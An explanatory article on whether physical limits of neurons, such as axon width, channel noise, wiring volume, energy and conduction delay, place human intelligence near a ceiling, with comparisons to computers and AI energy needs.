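# Physical limits on brains and whether human intelligence is near a ceiling

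## What would it mean for brains to be near a ceiling on intelligence?

The size of nerve cells, the length of their wiring, the speed of their signals and their supply of energy all limit what a brain can do. Researchers agree that these physical limits exist, but disagree about whether they add up to a ceiling on intelligence and whether humans are already close to it.

Michel Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, argues in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that our species has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". Simon Laughlin, a theoretical neuroscientist at Cambridge, told the journalist Douglas Fox for Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) that he expects diminishing returns and doubts there is any hard limit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about artificial intelligence, holds in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is about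 as efficient as any conventional computer could be on the same energy budget. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, rejects his physics. These people are not all arguing about the same thing, and explaining why requires some anatomy.

### Neurons and the tissue they form

A neuron, or nerve cell, usually has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and one long, thin fibre called an axon that carries the cell's output. An axon signals to another cell at a junction called a synapse.

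At rest, a neuron keeps its inside about 70 millivolts negative relative to its surroundings by pumping charged atoms, or ions, across its membrane. When a signal reaches a synapse, the tip of the incoming axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens tiny channels in the receiving membrane and lets ions through. Some synapses push the voltage up towards the point at which the cell fires, and others push it down. Whether the cell fires depends on the total, according to Woodruff's *What is a neuron?*, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Neuron Structure* places the summation where the axon leaves the cell body. If the total is high enough, channels there open rapidly and set off a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs the length of the axon and releases neurotransmitter at the far end. A stronger input produces more or earlier spikes, not bigger ones. Afterwards the pumps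 have to put the ions back, which uses energy.

Spikes travel faster along thick axons, and faster still along axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation. Myelin is also why brain tissue has two colours. Gray matter holds the cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and short local axons, so most of the calculating happens there. White matter consists mainly of long myelinated axons that link regions. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian forebrain, is a sheet of gray matter with white matter beneath it. The human cortex has a surface area of about 2,000 square centimetres. Hofman puts white matter at about 35 per cent of the human brain's volume, the highest share in any primate, compared with 9 per cent in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey.

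### The human brain in figures

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, roughly 2 per cent of the body, and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. The review *Synapses* derives that fifth from oxygen consumption, which is about 250 millilitres a minute for a resting adult, of which the brain takes about 49. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives the brain's energy use as 415 kilocalories a day, or about 20 watts. Other estimates are lower, such as Hofman's 15 watts and Cannell's 10, but the differences are small next to the factors of a thousand or a million that come up when people compare brains with computers.

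The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of these are in the cortex. Assuming 5,000 synapses per neuron, the whole brain has roughly 400 trillion synapses.

Much of the later arithmetic starts from the figure of 86 billion neurons, which comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, averaging 1,509 grams. The researchers broke the tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those that carried a protein found in neurons. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that four brains give only a very loose estimate of the average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. He found only one other study of the whole brain by the same technique. It covered five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion.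 The two groups differ in sex, age and brain weight, and nobody knows whether one of these or an error in procedure explains the gap. Roberto Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the standard figure, although the lower count came from his own laboratory. Nine brains are a small sample, but arguments about ceilings mostly depend on factors of two or ten, so an error of a quarter does not overturn them.

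### Four claims that go by one name

"Humans are near the ceiling" can mean at least four things:

- The fitness claim: humans are at the fitness optimum for an ape with our way of life. A little more brain would cost as much in surviving offspring as it brought in.
- The neuron claim: no brain built from neurons could be much smarter than ours, whatever it cost to grow and feed.
- The efficiency claim: brains compute about as efficiently as physics allows, efficiency being useful work per unit of energy, space or time.
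- The universal claim: no system of any kind, grown or manufactured, could be much smarter than we are.

If the universal claim is true, the neuron claim must be too, because a brain is one kind of system. Otherwise, knowing whether one claim is true gives us little evidence about the others.

If neurons benefit an animal only by making it more capable, the brain size that maximizes fitness is below the physical maximum, meaning the most capable brain that could be built from the same components regardless of its effect on fitness. Suppose *n* neurons give an animal a reproductive benefit *B*(*n*) and a loss *C*(*n*), both counted in surviving offspring. Selection favours more neurons as long as the next one adds more benefit than loss, and stops doing so where *B*′(*n*) = *C*′(*n*). Each extra neuron adds some loss, so *C*′ is positive at that point, and *B*′ must be too. A few more neurons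 would therefore have made the animal more capable but left it with fewer surviving offspring. This argument doesn't show how far away the physical maximum is, and capability might already be rising very little with each added neuron.

The other great apes show that the distance can be large. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a comparative study of neuron numbers, reports that the human brain obeys the same scaling rules as other primate brains, with the mass one would expect for its number of neurons. It stands out for how many neurons it has. The proposed explanation is that limited energy presumably holds down neuron numbers in other primates, and that our ancestors possibly got past that limit. If so, a gorilla may well have the best brain its diet and working day can support, which would make a fitness claim about gorillas true. A neuron claim would still be false, because human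 brains are made of the same sort of cells and are much smarter.

The energy explanation is a hypothesis, but the logical point doesn't depend on it. Any local disadvantage of larger brains could stop brains from growing, even if neurons could support more intelligence. One familiar candidate is the size of the birth canal in an upright ape. If the neuron claim is right, humans are not in a similar position, with a much better brain just out of evolutionary reach.

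Hofman's model predicts that if the brain kept growing on the present primate plan, its processing capacity would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times today's. Laughlin instead describes a curve that flattens. "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it," he told Fox. In the abstract of *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation* (2013), he wrote that energy supply and heat loss ultimately limit processing power. This is consistent with a flattening curve, since a limit of that kind moves when the energy supply changes.

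The efficiency claim can likewise be true while the universal claim is false, because a machine no more efficient than a brain can do more computing by using more power. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares a brain, at 12 watts, with Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of its day, at 21 million watts, or 1.75 million times as much power. Even if the brain wasted no energy, an equally efficient machine drawing Frontier's power could do 1.75 million times as much computing. A machine a thousand times less efficient could still do 1,750 times as much.

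Cannell accepts this. By his own figures, if hardware eventually reached the brain's 10 watts, the world's power supply could run up to a trillion brain-scale agents. The efficiency claim leaves open whether all that computing could produce one much smarter mind or only a very large number of agents. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* concludes that a superintelligence built on present-day semiconductor technology would need more energy than civilisation can supply, but that such a system is not impossible in principle.

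Cannell's claim that the brain is efficient covers operations per joule, operations per cubic millimetre, delay on learned tasks, the size of the circuit a task needs, and the amount of data learning needs. It does not cover the quality of the learned methods people use to do physics or design algorithms, so someone could accept the claim and still expect large gains from better methods running on the same tissue. Cannell also considers the brain efficient given its energy budget, even though he regards it as a million times slower than a digital computer.

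### How researchers measure intelligence

The neuron claim and the universal claim both use the word "smarter", but the evidence for and against them relies on at least four different measures of intelligence.

Researchers compare intelligence across animals by setting tasks or rating the complexity of behaviour, so rankings depend on the task. A honeybee has a brain of about a milligram but, according to Scientific American, finds its way through mazes and landscapes on a par with mammals. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, rejects the description of large-brained primates as uniformly "more intelligent". Researchers also use anatomical measures in place of behaviour. The best known is the encephalization quotient, a species' brain mass divided by the mass predicted from its body size. Humans have the highest quotient, at about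 7, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* compares capuchin monkeys with gorillas to show that the quotient does not reliably track cognitive ability.

Standardised IQ tests score people relative to one another, with the average fixed at 100, so the scale has no natural zero and cannot be extended to crows or computer chips. Tests of working memory, the ability to keep several items in mind at once, do give a count, but over a small range. Researchers look for features of the brain that go with high scores on these tests. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel's group in Utrecht found that people whose brain regions communicate through fewer intermediate regions tend to have higher IQs, and Edward Bullmore's group in Cambridge found something similar for working memory in 29 healthy volunteers.

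A third approach estimates how much information a brain processes per second instead of measuring behaviour. Hofman's limit is based on this measure. The answer depends heavily on the model of the neuron. Cannell reckons that a single graphics processor (GPU) from 2021 has roughly the raw computing power to run a brain-sized circuit at the brain's own speed, but far too little memory. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, treat the timing pattern of spikes across a whole group of neurons as the carrier of information, and calculate a maximum of 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 78,000 GPUs. The two estimates count different operations and are almost five orders of magnitude apart. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that measuring a nervous system in a computer's units may be a mistake, and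 Ma and Guo concede that their model circuits are not well suited to such arithmetic.

Machines are measured by their scores on tasks. Cannell's examples, all from 2021 or earlier, include ImageNet, a test in which the system has five guesses to name what is in a photograph. People without special training managed about 75 per cent, trained people up to 95, and the best programs about 99. Another example is the board game Go, where by his estimate the program AlphaZero reached champion level after about 40,000 games, or as many as a professional plays in ten years. Machines have since been tested on much harder tasks. A task score shows clearly what a system did but very little about its other abilities, since even a pocket calculator outperforms every mathematician at long multiplication.

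Converting a result from one of these measures to another requires a rule, such as how many IQ points or solved maze problems a doubling of operations per second would add. Machine learning has a partial rule for its own systems, in which prediction error falls as a power of the computing used in training, and Cannell takes brains to follow the same law. Even if he is right, the law does not relate prediction error to IQ scores, and it would not convert Hofman's 3,500 cubic centimetres into anything a psychologist could test. Studies of people use real test scores, but only from brains of ordinary human size, and a trend within that range may not continue in a brain two or three times larger.

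A recent exchange shows how easily energy efficiency, computing capacity and intelligence can be confused. Ma and Guo calculated from their model that the human brain must release at least 2.37 watts of heat to do its computing. They used the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, which is *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so they put its efficiency at 79 per cent. This is a very strong claim, and it is disputed. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) places neural processing far from the limit, citing measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, more than ten million times the minimum. In *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, a commentary on Ma and Guo's work, Wang (2026) accepted the 79 per cent figure and took their estimates for five species as a sign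 that the human brain had reached an "unparalleled level of natural intelligence". Those estimates covered bytes stored and operations per second in a worm, a fruit fly, an ant, a mouse and a human, and included no test of intelligence.

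## Why can neurons not simply be made smaller and faster?

If neurons could become much smaller and faster without losing reliability, a skull of the same size could hold a better brain, and the neuron claim would be false. The main obstacle is the axons. A thinner axon carries spikes more slowly, and below a certain width it fires by accident.

### How a spike travels

An axon at rest is negative inside and has more sodium outside than in, so sodium ions flow in wherever a sodium channel opens. These channels tend to open when the voltage around them rises. A spike moves along an unmyelinated axon by repeating the same cycle at each point:

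1. Sodium enters, the local voltage rises, and the rise opens more sodium channels.
2. The patch is now positive compared with the resting stretch ahead, so current flows forward through the fluid inside the axon.
3. The forward current raises the voltage ahead until the sodium channels there open too.
4. Behind the peak, the sodium channels shut and stay locked for a moment, which stops the spike from running backwards. Potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the inside turns negative again.

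Only the first three steps set the spike's speed. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, traced variations in speed to the leading edge of the spike, where few sodium channels have opened yet. Membrane behind the peak has little effect on speed because it cannot drive current forward.

### Why a faster axon takes up so much more space

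For an unmyelinated axon, Scurfield and Latimer (2018), in *A computational study of the impact of inhomogeneous internodal lengths*, give the balance of currents at each point as

*C* ∂*V*/∂*t* + *I* = (*d*/4*R*) ∂²*V*/∂*x*²

Here *V* is the voltage, *x* the distance along the axon, *t* the time and *d* the diameter. *C* is the charge per volt on a unit area of membrane, *I* is the current through the channels in that area, and *R* is the resistivity of the fluid inside the axon. The right-hand side is the net current arriving through the core. The factor *d*/4 is the core's cross-sectional area, π*d*²/4, divided by the circumference of the membrane it supplies, π*d*.

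If distance is measured in units of √*d*, so that *y* = *x*/√*d*, the diameter cancels and the equation becomes *C* ∂*V*/∂*t* + *I* = (1/4*R*) ∂²*V*/∂*y*². Axons with the same membrane all obey this equation, whatever their width, so a spike covers the same number of units per second in all of them. Each unit is √*d* long, so the spike's speed is proportional to √*d*.

As a rule of thumb, the speed of a signal in an unmyelinated axon, in metres per second, is about the square root of the axon's diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). For the squid's giant axon, which is half a millimetre thick, this gives 22 metres per second, in line with measurements. For the thin local axons of the cortex, which average 0.3 micrometres, it gives about 0.55 metres per second. Estimates from cat visual cortex, collected in *Synaptic connections formed by patchy projections of pyramidal cells*,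 range from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second.

Myelin wraps an axon in roughly 100 layers of membrane, which cuts the capacitance *C* by a factor of about 100 and raises the resistance to leaks by the same factor. Most of the current entering one end of a wrapped segment therefore reaches the other end. The sodium channels that regenerate the spike sit in short bare gaps between the segments, called nodes of Ranvier, so only the membrane in the gaps needs much charging. If the gaps have length *m* and lie a distance *L* apart, Scurfield and Latimer's approximation gives a speed √(*L*/*m*) times that of a bare axon. Since a bare axon's speed is proportional to √*d*, where *d* is its width, the myelinated axon's speed is proportional to √(*Ld*/*m*). If *L* grows in proportion to *d* while *m* stays fixed, the speed is proportional to *d*. Schmidt and Knösche (2019), in *Action potential propagation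 and synchronisation in myelinated axons*, note that the first computer model to reproduce this linear relationship also needed segments that lengthened in proportion to the axon's width.

The formula is only approximate. Halving the segments should cut the speed by a factor of 1.41, but in Scurfield and Latimer's detailed simulation of a fibre 10 micrometres thick, it cut the speed by a factor of 1.27, from 40 to 32 metres per second. The fastest myelinated axons reach about 120 metres per second, according to *From modelling to understanding* (2024).

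An axon's volume per unit length grows as the square of its diameter. In an unmyelinated axon, the diameter has to grow as the square of the signal speed, so the volume grows as the fourth power of the speed, and doubling the speed takes 16 times the volume. In a myelinated axon, the diameter grows in proportion to the speed, so doubling the speed takes four times the volume. The 16-fold figure is less certain for the thinnest axons. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* cites evidence that speed rises in proportion to diameter in fine unmyelinated axons of vertebrates, so doubling the speed would take only four times the volume there too.

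Thicker axons also take up more space, which pushes cells apart. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, takes axons and dendrites to fill about two-thirds of gray matter in roughly equal shares, so local axons fill about a third. Suppose every local axon became *a* times as wide and nothing else changed. The tissue would become *s* times as wide, where *s*³ = 2/3 + *a*²*s*/3, because each axon would have *a*² times the cross-section and be *s* times as long. Spikes would move √*a* times as fast, so travel times would change by a factor of *s*/√*a*. With *a* = 4, spikes would move twice as fast, but the tissue would be 2.4 times as wide and signals would take 18 per cent longer to cross it. The best width, about 1.6 times the present one, would shorten travel times by only 6 per cent. This is a rough calculation, but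 it suggests that the cortex has little to gain from thicker local axons.

Myelin speeds up an axon's signals while adding less volume than widening the axon would, and some brain axons as thin as 0.2 micrometres have it. But a typical sheath roughly doubles the cross-section of the fibre, and an axon cannot form synapses through it. Local axons make synapses all along their length, so they cannot be wrapped from end to end.

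### Why thin axons are noisy

An ion channel is a single protein that changes shape to open or close a pore. It is so small that the random motion of molecules at body temperature can flip it open or closed. Raising the voltage only makes a channel more likely to be open at any instant.

Having many channels averages out this flicker. If *n* channels each open independently with probability *p*, the average number open is *np* and the typical deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). As a share of the average, the deviation shrinks as 1/√*n*. Halving the relative noise therefore takes four times as many channels, and *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* points out that the cell also needs extra pumps and energy to support them.

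An axon's diameter, *d*, determines the number of channels that take part, *n*. The forward current reaches a stretch of membrane whose circumference is proportional to *d* and whose length is proportional to √*d*, so *n* is proportional to *d*^(3/2) and the relative noise to *d*^(−3/4). An axon a tenth as wide has about a thirtieth as many channels taking part and nearly six times the relative noise.

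In a narrower axon, each open channel also changes the voltage more, because current has fewer ways to escape. *Energy and the Designs of Brains*, a set of talk slides by Laughlin, lists typical resistances of 10^11 ohms for an open channel and 10^9 ohms for the cell around it, with a tenth of a volt driving the current. One opening then shifts the cell's voltage by about a thousandth of a volt, far too little to make it fire. In the thinnest axons the two resistances are similar, and a single channel that stays open long enough can set off a spike.

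### How thin an axon can be

In *Ion-channel noise places limits on the miniaturization of the brain's wiring* (2005), Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated axons in which each ion channel switched randomly and independently, using data from rodent cortex and squid. According to an extract in BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, accidental spikes exceed 0.02 per second once the diameter falls to between 0.15 and 0.3 micrometres. Another extract in BioNumbers gives critical diameters of 0.15 micrometres for the mammalian axon and 0.2 for the squid's. Below these diameters the rate of accidental spikes climbs exponentially, and at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres they swamp the real ones.

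These two thresholds explain an apparent conflict with Laughlin's statement to Scientific American that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres (0.15 to 0.2 micrometres). His figures match the critical diameters, where accidental spikes first appear. But the rate there is 0.02 per second, or one spike every 50 seconds, which would not make an axon useless. The article's other numbers, about six accidental spikes a second in the brain's smallest axons and over 100 if they shrank slightly, belong to the lower threshold. *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) reported an earlier simulation that fits these numbers, with more than five accidental spikes a second below 100 nanometres. So noise begins to matter at roughly 150 to 300 nanometres, and communication breaks down at 80 to 100.

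Real axons come close to these widths. The thinnest known are about 0.1 micrometres wide. The parallel fibres of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, average 0.2 micrometres. The local branches of pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, average 0.3, and gray matter contains up to four kilometres of these branches per cubic millimetre. Many of them are thinner than average, so a good share of cortical wiring probably lies in the range where accidental spikes start, although the average is still three times the width at which communication breaks down.

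Thin axons lose information even when almost every spike gets through, because random channel behaviour shifts the spikes' timing. In their 2007 paper, Faisal and Laughlin sent the same ten-second input 60 times down a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide and 2 millimetres long, changing only the random behaviour of the channels. The axon produced about one accidental spike per second. Fewer than 1 per cent of spikes went missing, even in thinner axons, but the typical spread in arrival times rose from 0.38 milliseconds at the start to about 0.6 at the far end, and the information per spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. For thin axons a centimetre long, they expect that receiving cells could detect whether two spikes coincided only to within 5 or 10 milliseconds at best. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

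These results all come from simulations. The effects persisted when the properties of the membrane and channels were varied by 50 per cent up or down, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one particular choice of values. But they are hard to check by experiment, because thin axons are hard to record from and the usual experiments on pairs of cells span only about half a millimetre, where the predicted spread is 0.1 milliseconds.

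The simulated axons were also smooth cylinders, unlike real ones. Griswold, Bonilla-Quintana and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, froze mouse brain tissue under high pressure to preserve its shape. They found unmyelinated axons made of beads about 200 nanometres wide, joined by threads about 60 nanometres wide. The threads are thinner than the supposed minimum, so an axon can be narrower than that in places. Finding the noise limit for beaded axons would require simulating them. Thin axons also have to carry mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Castelfranco and Alcami (2025), in *Mitochondria delay action potential propagation*, calculated that a mitochondrion filling 60 per cent of the cross-section of a 0.2-micrometre axon slows a passing spike by 36 per cent.

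Cell bodies have a similar problem. In the models of *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments under 5 micrometres across fired more than ten accidental spikes a second. They also seemed too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their spikes.

### Other limits on speed and reliability

A spike takes 1 to 2 milliseconds from start to recovery, so even a fast-firing neuron can fire only several hundred times a second. A shorter spike would need ion channels that open and close faster, as well as larger currents to charge the membrane in less time.

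Synapses add a delay of their own, typically some tenths of a millisecond or more. The arriving spike must first open calcium channels, and the calcium then triggers the release of a packet of neurotransmitter, which has to drift across the gap. Many small synapses release one packet or none in response to a spike, and the chance of release is often low. Noise in the axon makes the response more variable still. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* found in simulations that random channel openings changed the shape of spikes in axons up to 1 micrometre wide, and the shape of a spike affects how much calcium enters. Using several synapses in parallel makes the signal more reliable but takes more energy. According to Laughlin's slides, both the bits per second and the energy per bit in the fly's eye increase with the number of synapses.

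More reliable channels are possible in principle. Laughlin told Scientific American that a channel is like a switch on a spring, where a stronger spring resists accidental flips but takes more work to move. In the simplest physical model, heat flips a channel at a rate proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier and *kT*, about 4 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, is the scale of thermal energy. Raising the barrier by 2.3 *kT* cuts accidental openings tenfold. Each spike must then supply the extra energy for every channel it opens, through a larger voltage swing or more electric charge on the channel's moving parts. Existing channels are therefore a compromise between noise and energy.

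### What a minimum axon width means for the whole brain

The limit applies to axons built from one family of proteins. Faisal and Laughlin allow that thin axons could escape the noise if their channels and membranes were very different from known ones. Rearranging the known channels might also help. *Saltatory conduction in unmyelinated axons* simulated fibres 0.1 micrometres wide and found that clusters of sodium channels let spikes jump from one cluster to the next, much as they do between the gaps in myelin.

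Even if the noise limit is firm, it is not the main reason cortical axons are as wide as they are. By the same rough calculation as before, shrinking every local axon from 0.3 to 0.1 micrometres would make gray matter about 30 per cent smaller, but signals would take about 54 per cent longer to cross it. In a brain that needed fast local signals, axons would therefore stay well above the minimum width set by noise.

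The minimum width of an axon limits how much wiring fits into a cubic millimetre, so a brain cannot be improved indefinitely by making its parts smaller. It does not limit accuracy in the same way, because several axons can carry the same signal. If their errors are independent, averaging over four axons halves the error and averaging over a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Each further gain in accuracy takes many more axons, which fits Laughlin's expectation of diminishing returns better than a hard stop. A brain can also use thick axons where timing matters and thin ones elsewhere, or add neurons without shrinking any of them. The minimum width does not determine how many extra neurons would be useful.

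## What happens to wiring and delay as a brain grows?

A brain can gain neurons by getting bigger. But each new neuron has to exchange signals with others, and in a bigger brain those signals travel further. How useful the extra neurons are depends partly on how fast wiring and delays grow with brain size.

### Why each neuron reaches a smaller share of the others

Because axons carry signals one way, each of *U* units must send its own link to the other *U* − 1 to connect them all directly, for a total of *U*(*U* − 1) links. A thousand units need 999,000 links and 2,000 units need 3,998,000, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the links. Hofman contrasts this with a branching network, in which each unit has only a few neighbours and the number of links grows in proportion to the number of units.

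No large brain connects every neuron to every other, but even if each neuron contacts only a fixed share of the rest, doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the connections. At a share of 1 per cent, 1,000 neurons have about 10 contacts each and 10,000 in total, while 2,000 neurons have about 20 each and 40,000 in total. Ringo (1991), in *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, argued that a growing brain cannot keep this share constant, because axons would take up much of any added volume and their greater length would slow the brain's computing. He suggested that larger brains may become more specialized as the share falls.

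The human cortex has 16 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, so each neuron contacts at most one in three million of the others. In *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, Karbowski (2003) used the finding that a cubic millimetre of gray matter holds about the same number of synapses in all mammals to calculate that two cortical neurons are about 170 times less likely to connect in a human than in a rat, whose brain is about 600 times smaller.

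Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, estimated how large a fully connected circuit could be. They counted two neurons as connected if their fibres came close enough to form a synapse. A circuit of *n* neurons then needs room for about *n*² synapses, so its volume grows as *n*². Its width, and therefore the delay across it, grows as *n*^(2/3). If the delay must stay near a millisecond, about as long as a spike lasts, the circuit can have roughly 10,000 neurons. That is about as many as in a cortical column, a small block of neighbouring cells running through the depth of the cortex. Ten billion neurons wired the same way would take seconds to exchange a signal. At 0.3 cubic micrometres per synapse, they would fill about 30 cubic metres, the size of a small room.

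### How much white matter a bigger brain needs

In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species and found that white matter volume grows as about the 1.23 power of gray matter volume, so doubling the gray matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. Hofman extends a similar trend to brains larger than ours when he calculates his limit.

Zhang and Sejnowski explained the exponent by geometry. They assumed that every square millimetre of cortex sends out long axons with the same total cross-section. White matter volume is then proportional to the area of the cortex times the average length of the axons. The area is the gray volume *G* divided by the cortical thickness *T*. If the brain is compact, the average axon length grows in proportion to the brain's width, or *G*^(1/3). White matter should therefore grow as *G*^(4/3)/*T*. Thickness increases only slowly, at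 roughly the 1/9 power of brain volume, which lowers the predicted exponent from 1.33 to about 1.22. The first assumption already includes Ringo's conclusion, because it gives each patch of cortex a fixed cross-section of long axons however many other patches there are.

Other researchers have since questioned whether one law covers all mammals. The exponents that Karbowski collected ranged from 1.22 to 1.33, depending on the species included. Among 18 monkeys and apes, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives 1.18, with a confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30, which includes Zhang and Sejnowski's figure. But *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports separate curves for rodents and primates. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* concludes that there is no universal relationship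 between white and gray matter volume and that white matter does not follow a rule of least wiring. It instead attributes the ratio of white to gray matter to how the cortex folds.

According to the exponents in *Different scaling*, doubling the number of cortical neurons makes the whole cortex about 3.1 times as large in a rodent but only twice as large in a primate. Primate neurons stay almost as densely packed as their number rises, while rodent neurons spread out and gain more synapses each. The rates in a later paper by Karbowski, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, imply that when the neurons double, the chance that any two of them connect falls by about 25 per cent in rodents and 45 per cent in primates. Primates thus fit more neurons into the same volume, but their network is sparser.

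### How long signals take to cross

Wen and Chklovskii also worked out how quickly signals could cross a brain with sparse long-distance wiring. If each of *N* neurons sends one long myelinated axon of diameter *D* across a brain of width *L*, the axons take up a volume of about *NLD*². That volume has to fit into *L*³, so *L* is at least about *D*√*N*. A myelinated axon carries spikes at about 5 metres per second for each micrometre of its diameter. Thicker axons are faster, but they widen the brain in the same proportion, so the diameter cancels out when distance is divided by speed. The minimum average crossing time therefore depends only on √*N*.

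The minimum average crossing time is about 20 milliseconds for a human cortex, assuming 10 billion neurons, and about 0.6 milliseconds for a mouse cortex with 10 million. These figures are good only to a factor of ten or so, but the delay grows with the square root of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons would lengthen the average crossing by about 41 per cent.

James Ringo and colleagues had reached a similar figure from anatomy in *Time is of the essence* (1994). Most fibres in the human corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, are less than a micrometre thick. An average myelinated fibre between the left and right temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, would take over 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. One crossing might be tolerable, but if the two sides had to adjust to each other over five round trips, the travel alone would take a quarter of a second.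 Ringo and colleagues conjectured that fast, detailed tasks are therefore handled in one hemisphere, along with other tasks that use the same circuits. On this view, the hemispheres specialize because the brain is large, and elephants and whales should show strong specialization too.

There is some support for this in people. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* that larger human brains favour connections within a hemisphere over connections between the two, in both sexes, and regarded the hypothesis as confirmed for humans. This doesn't show that delay is the cause, because long axons also take up more space, and a need to save volume would push brains in the same direction.

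Some signals cross the cortex much faster than the average. In 2008 Samuel Wang and colleagues compared white matter in mammals from shrews to whales. They found that small brains have many thin, unmyelinated axons, and larger brains have a greater share of thick, myelinated ones. Signals in the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, even in large brains. A signal in an unmyelinated axon 0.3 micrometres thick would take about 180 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Wang's group suggested that slow axons carry information in how often they fire, since their spikes arrive at less predictable times.

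Mixing axons of different widths makes sense because thickening only the few that need to be fast takes much less space than thickening them all. Making one axon in a hundred five times as thick would add about 24 per cent to the total volume of the axons, while thickening all of them that much would multiply it by 25. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most axons in the corpus callosum have similar widths in different species, and only a few are much thicker in large brains. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that the human fibres linking neighbouring areas are thinner and less myelinated than those linking distant ones.

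Energy, as well as distance, limits how much a large brain can communicate. Wang's group estimated from axon sizes and the energy available to each volume of cortex that the axons could sustain an average of at most 7 ± 2 spikes per second. At that rate, the typical axon sends one spike every 110 to 200 milliseconds, several times longer than an average spike takes to cross between hemispheres.

### Does the layout of the brain minimize delay or wiring?

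Conduction delay can explain why gray and white matter are separate. If long axons ran straight through the local circuits, they would push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen every local path. Thickening the local axons could not make up for this, because signal speed in them rises only with the square root of their diameter. Wen and Chklovskii calculated that gathering the long axons into separate tracts reduces delay once their combined cross-section exceeds that of a local circuit. A long axon should then leave the gray matter by the shortest route, even if this makes its whole path longer.

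The model predicts that gray matter forms a layer about a millimetre thick, which is the right order of magnitude for the cortex, and that this thickness barely changes with brain size. It is less accurate for small brains, where it predicts that bundles of axons should pierce a thicker mass of gray matter. A mouse's cortex is instead a smooth sheet.

*Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, by Karbowski, describes an earlier calculation by Chklovskii and colleagues about wiring within the gray matter. Let *V* be the volume of a piece of tissue, *F* the volume of everything in it except axons and dendrites, and *d* the diameter of those fibres. Their length is proportional to the width of the tissue, so *V* = *F* + *kV*^(1/3)*d*², where *k* is a constant. The signal delay is proportional to *V*^(1/3)/√*d*. It is lowest when *V* − *F* is three-fifths of *V*, so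 axons and dendrites should fill about 60 per cent of gray matter.

Real gray matter comes close, at about two-thirds, which by the same formula puts the delay less than 1 per cent above the minimum. But any share between 40 and 80 per cent gives a delay within 5 per cent of the minimum, so the match is weaker evidence for optimization than it looks.

The evidence is worse for the idea that brains place their parts to use the least possible wire. Earlier studies had reported such layouts for 11 areas at the front of the macaque cortex and for clusters of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, tested larger networks with measured positions. They kept every connection but had a computer swap parts, three at a time, to reduce the total wire. This produced large savings in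 every network.

They then kept the parts in place and replaced each network's links with an equal number of the shortest possible ones. This saved even more wire, but signals took more steps to get from one part to another.

| Network | Wire saved by moving the parts | Average steps in the real network | Average steps with only the shortest links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex, 95 areas | 32% | 1.9 | 2.45 |
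| *C. elegans*, 277 neurons | 48% | 4.0 | 36.9 |
| *C. elegans*, 131 neurons in the head | 49% | 3.7 | 8.8 |

The 32 per cent saving for the macaque is probably too high, because some swaps put a small area where a very large one had been. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, they still saved 12.5 per cent. They also confirmed the earlier result for the 11 frontal areas, so least-wire placement may hold within a closely connected region but not across the whole cortex. Still, random shuffles of all the macaque areas used at least 14 per cent more wire than the real layout.

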